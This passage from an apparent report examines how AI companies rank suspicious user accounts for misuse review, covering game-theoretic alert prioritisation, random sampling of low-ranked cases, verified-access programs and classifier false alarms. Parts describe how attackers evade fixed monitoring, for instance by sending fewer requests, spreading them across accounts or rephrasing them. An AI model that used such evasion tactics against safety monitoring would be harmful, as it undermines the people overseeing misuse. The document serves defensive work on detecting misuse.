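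The test contained far more attacks than a real queue would. If half the scenarios were attacks, the results imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, a million accounts that included 100 malicious users would produce 75 correct flags and about 36,000 false ones. A company would have to use Magnet on accounts that other checks had already picked out, or require more components before flagging anyone.

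The attacks came from only two areas, phishing and homemade incendiary devices. Magnet also assumes that each attacker uses only one user ID. Isak and Dressman suggest that payment details, device fingerprints or IP addresses could link an attacker's accounts, but did not test this.

### How attackers adapt to a fixed order

Attackers can adapt to any fixed ranking. If a company always reviews the accounts with the most requests first, a careful actor can send fewer requests or spread them across more accounts. If it always reviews network intrusion cases first, the actor can ask for the same help in another form.

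Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, treated the ranking of alerts as a game between a defender and an attacker. Each round has four steps:

1. Ordinary users trigger false alerts.
2. The attacker sees the waiting alerts, knows the defender's policy and chooses attacks within a limited budget.
3. The attacks trigger more alerts, which mix with the false ones.
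4. The defender sees how many alerts of each type are waiting and chooses which to inspect, also within a limited budget.

The defender stops an attack by inspecting any one of the alerts it triggers, and otherwise suffers a loss that depends on the kind of attack. The attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, so the defender's best policy is the one that minimizes the loss from the attacker's best response.

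This policy usually involves chance. Suppose the defender can inspect only one of two queues, and that an attack missed in the first costs 10 units and one missed in the second costs 8. If the defender always inspects the first queue, the attacker will always use the second and cause a loss of 8. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 5, because the attacker will choose the costlier attack and succeed half the time. The defender can do slightly better by inspecting the first queue with probability p, chosen so that both attacks are equally attractive:

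10 × (1 − p) = 8 × p

This gives a p of about 0.56 and an average loss of 4.4. The attacker may know the probability, but can't know which queue the defender will inspect this time.

Real systems have too many combinations of alerts to solve by hand. Tong and colleagues trained one neural network to find a good defence against the current attacks and another to find a good attack against the current defences. They added each new policy to a pool, recalculated the best mixture for each side, and repeated this until neither side could improve much, which took fewer than 15 rounds.

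In an experiment on network intrusions, the resulting policy did 50% better than dividing inspections equally among the types of alert. Equal division did much better than the fixed priorities built into Suricata, the widely used detection program that produced the alerts. The attacker could get around the fixed priorities by choosing attacks whose alerts the defender rarely inspected.

The number of alerts was also a poor indicator of damage in these data. An attack labelled "infiltration" triggered 2,266 alerts and had a loss rating of 1.4, while a botnet attack triggered 166 alerts and had a rating of 6.0. The ratings came from CVSS scores, so they describe technical severity, not what a victim lost.

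Quiet attacks also have an advantage when the defender picks alerts at random. If the defender inspects 5% of all alerts, an attack that triggers n alerts escapes with a probability of about

0.95ⁿ

If every alert had an equal chance of being inspected, a web attack in the experiment that triggered six alerts would escape detection about 74% of the time, while a brute-force attack that triggered 1,230 would practically never escape. A defender therefore has to inspect a larger share of the types of alerts produced by damaging attacks that trigger few alerts.

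In a second experiment, on credit card fraud, the policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives. But when the attacker chose the most damaging frauds first, an older game-based method called RIO beat the policy by 8% with a small inspection budget and by 13% with a large one. However, a cleverer attacker could make RIO's results nearly 18% worse. The new policy gives up some performance against simple attackers in return for protection against ones that adapt.

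Misjudging the attacker's budget made the results only about 5% worse for intrusions and less than 10% worse for fraud. An AI company has a harder problem, because the model assumes the defender knows what each attack costs and which alerts it triggers. It also assumes an analyst who inspects a real alert always recognises it as real, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge account and misjudged it.

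Most companies can use the main idea without the neural networks. They could review every one of the few cases that need immediate action, then choose which others to review by a weighted lottery that favors higher-priority cases. Tong and colleagues' system similarly selects every alert of a type that ordinary users never trigger, and applies the learned policy to the remaining types.

### Random review of low-ranked cases

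Choosing some cases by lottery also lets a team find out what its ranking misses. A team that read only the busiest accounts would not discover serious cases that the ranking had placed too low, and the same would be true when monitoring insiders. The Magnet method has a similar limitation, because it can find only the attacks that experts have listed in advance.

The remedy is to review a random sample of the cases that the ranking puts at the bottom. If the team reads n of N low-ranked cases, it can estimate the harm it missed as

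missed harm ≈ (N / n) × harm found in the sample

Suppose 10,000 cases rank too low for review. The team reads 200 of them and finds two harmful ones, with 5 and 50 units of harm. Each case read represents 50 of the 10,000, so the estimated total is 2,750 units. Most of that estimate comes from one case, so the true total could be far lower or higher.

If a team reads 300 random cases and finds none harmful, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the group are harmful. A group of 10,000 could still include up to about 100 harmful cases. Small samples are therefore good for finding common mistakes but may miss the rarest and worst cases. A team can improve its chances of finding these by sampling more heavily where a mistake would be serious, such as in low-ranked cases about biology, and correcting for the uneven sampling in its estimate.

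Reviewers shouldn't know whether a case came from the top of the ranking or from the random sample. If they do, they may read the random cases less carefully and find less in them.

### Verified access

Some cases need less investigation if the company already knows who the user is. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone repairing the software or someone planning to attack it. OpenAI's access program, introduced in February, lets security professionals verify their identity and then use the models with fewer interruptions. They still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

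In April, OpenAI expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also added tiers, and customers in the highest ones could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the change as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

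Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does much the same. It began with the Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the company would extend it to the more powerful Mythos. Anthropic says the program now has three tiers of access. Ordinary tasks such as reviewing code and fixing known flaws don't require verification, but professionals may have to apply for it to confirm that an exploit works or to run an authorised penetration test.

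Verification helps with ranking because it changes the probability of malice for everyone who asks for such help. Suppose 1,000 users ask for help with exploits and 50 of them are malicious. If 855 of the 950 honest users pass verification and five of the malicious ones slip through, the results are:

| | Honest | Malicious | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Not verified | 95 | 45 | 32% |

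Reviewers who concentrated on the unverified users would have 140 people to check instead of 1,000, and would still find 90% of the malicious ones. In practice, many honest users won't apply for verification, so the unverified group will be larger and a smaller share of it will be malicious.

The five who slip through would be more dangerous than five unverified malicious users, because they would have access to more capable or less restricted models. A thief who stole a verified customer's API key would have the same access. In the priority rule, verification should therefore lower the estimated probability of malice but raise the estimated harm if the user is malicious. Both programs deal with cybersecurity, so neither would help with a biology project like D.

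### Privacy and false accusations

Nearly every method that ranks cases better than request counts do requires a company to know more about its users. A company can count requests without reading them, but it has to keep and analyse what people write to judge an actor's target or follow an attack over several sessions. Linking accounts by payment details or devices requires still more information about users.

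Companies that offer *zero data retention*, which means they don't keep customers' requests, already face this conflict. OpenAI warns that it may limit zero-retention use of its more permissive models, particularly when customers reach the models through another company's platform and OpenAI can't see who they are or what they want. Customers must allow data retention to join Anthropic's verification program. A hospital's security team might therefore have to choose between keeping its requests private and getting the fullest help.

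A company can reduce the intrusion by keeping less data. A system like Magnet could store a list of components for each user and delete old conversations sooner, but reviewers would then have less evidence to confirm or dismiss a flag. Random review of low-ranked cases is harder to justify to users because it means reading the conversations of people who have given little cause for suspicion. Removing names and limiting the sample to accounts that a classifier has already flagged would help.

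The priority rule also makes false accusations more likely if a company misuses it. C ranks first even though there is a 60% chance that the user is innocent, perhaps a tester whom the hospital hired. A high priority is a reason to read the case soon, but it should not affect whether the evidence justifies a ban. In cases like D, 95 out of 100 researchers would be innocent, so reporting them all to the police would do a lot of damage. Lighter measures, such as asking for proof of authorisation or blocking one kind of request, make more sense when the harm is great and the evidence is weak.

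Automated judgements add to the risk. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested 11 systems that classify prompts as harmful or harmless. The systems wrongly flagged between 0% and 18.9% of harmless prompts. LLM Guard, the system with no false alarms, almost never recognised a plainly stated harmful request. GPT-4, which had the best overall score, wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts, or 15,000 per million. These were older models judging single prompts, so newer ones that see whole conversations may do better.

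Mariaccia and colleagues also labelled each prompt separately for how harmful it was and whether it used a trick to get past the safeguards. Triage could make the same distinction, because somebody may use an elaborate trick to get a harmless answer. A system that treats the trick itself as harm will flag curious users along with dangerous ones.

### What the companies have changed

Anthropic has made the clearest move away from counting activity. Guru and colleagues report that the company updated its classifiers to look for its highest-risk actors and extended its *probes*, another kind of detector, to warning signs from their study. On its most capable models, Anthropic now also blocks some requests as they arrive, including attempts to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. It sends riskier work that could serve either attack or defence through the verification program. If the classifier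 is accurate, blocking requests on arrival can be better than even the best ranking, because it prevents some harm without using reviewers' time.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on who the user is, but repetition still matters in its decisions. According to SC Media, the company uses both automated and human review and considers severity, repeat behaviour and legal obligations. Repeated violations can be good evidence of intent, especially after a warning, but they are weaker evidence if the same faulty classifier flagged them all. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI revised its criteria for notifying the police, and the revised criteria let reviewers act on severe possible harm with less complete evidence.

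Google's reports focus more on protecting its models, for example against a campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning. Its Facade system is closer to a new way of ranking people, but Google uses it to find malicious insiders, so it doesn't show how the company ranks suspicious Gemini users.

None of these changes came with a published comparison of the old and new rankings. The companies gave plausible reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether company investigators now find more of the worst cases.

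### Measuring success

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure because it rewards easy cases. Suppose one team spends 96 hours on 48 cases like A, and another spends the same time on 12 cases like C. The first team would ban about 46 malicious users and prevent about 228 units of harm. The second would ban about five but prevent 1,920 units.

A better measure is the share of all severe harm that a team finds for each hour of work. Calculating it requires an estimate of the severe cases that the team missed. Random review provides one estimate, and reports from victims, police and other companies provide another. If the team found x severe cases, outsiders reported y, and z cases were on both lists, the total is roughly

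x × y / z

If the team finds 40 cases, outsiders report 20 and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 80, so the team found about half. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. The method assumes the two lists are independent. If the team and outsiders both tend to notice highly active attackers, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will leave out many less active ones.

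A company could also compare two rankings directly. It could randomly split incoming cases in half, rank one half by activity and the other by expected harm, and give investigators the same number of hours for each half. People who did not know which ranking had selected a case would then judge its severity. Otherwise, a team rewarded for finding severe cases might rate ordinary ones as severe.

Severe cases may be too rare to show quickly which ranking works better. At most seven of the 793 actors in Verizon's analysis were in the high or critical tier, so dividing a year's cases between two rankings might leave three or four severe cases in each. The company could add simulated attacks to both queues, including some that are quiet, narrow and spread over several accounts. A ranking that missed these would need work, though even one that found them all might still miss attacks its designers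 hadn't thought of.
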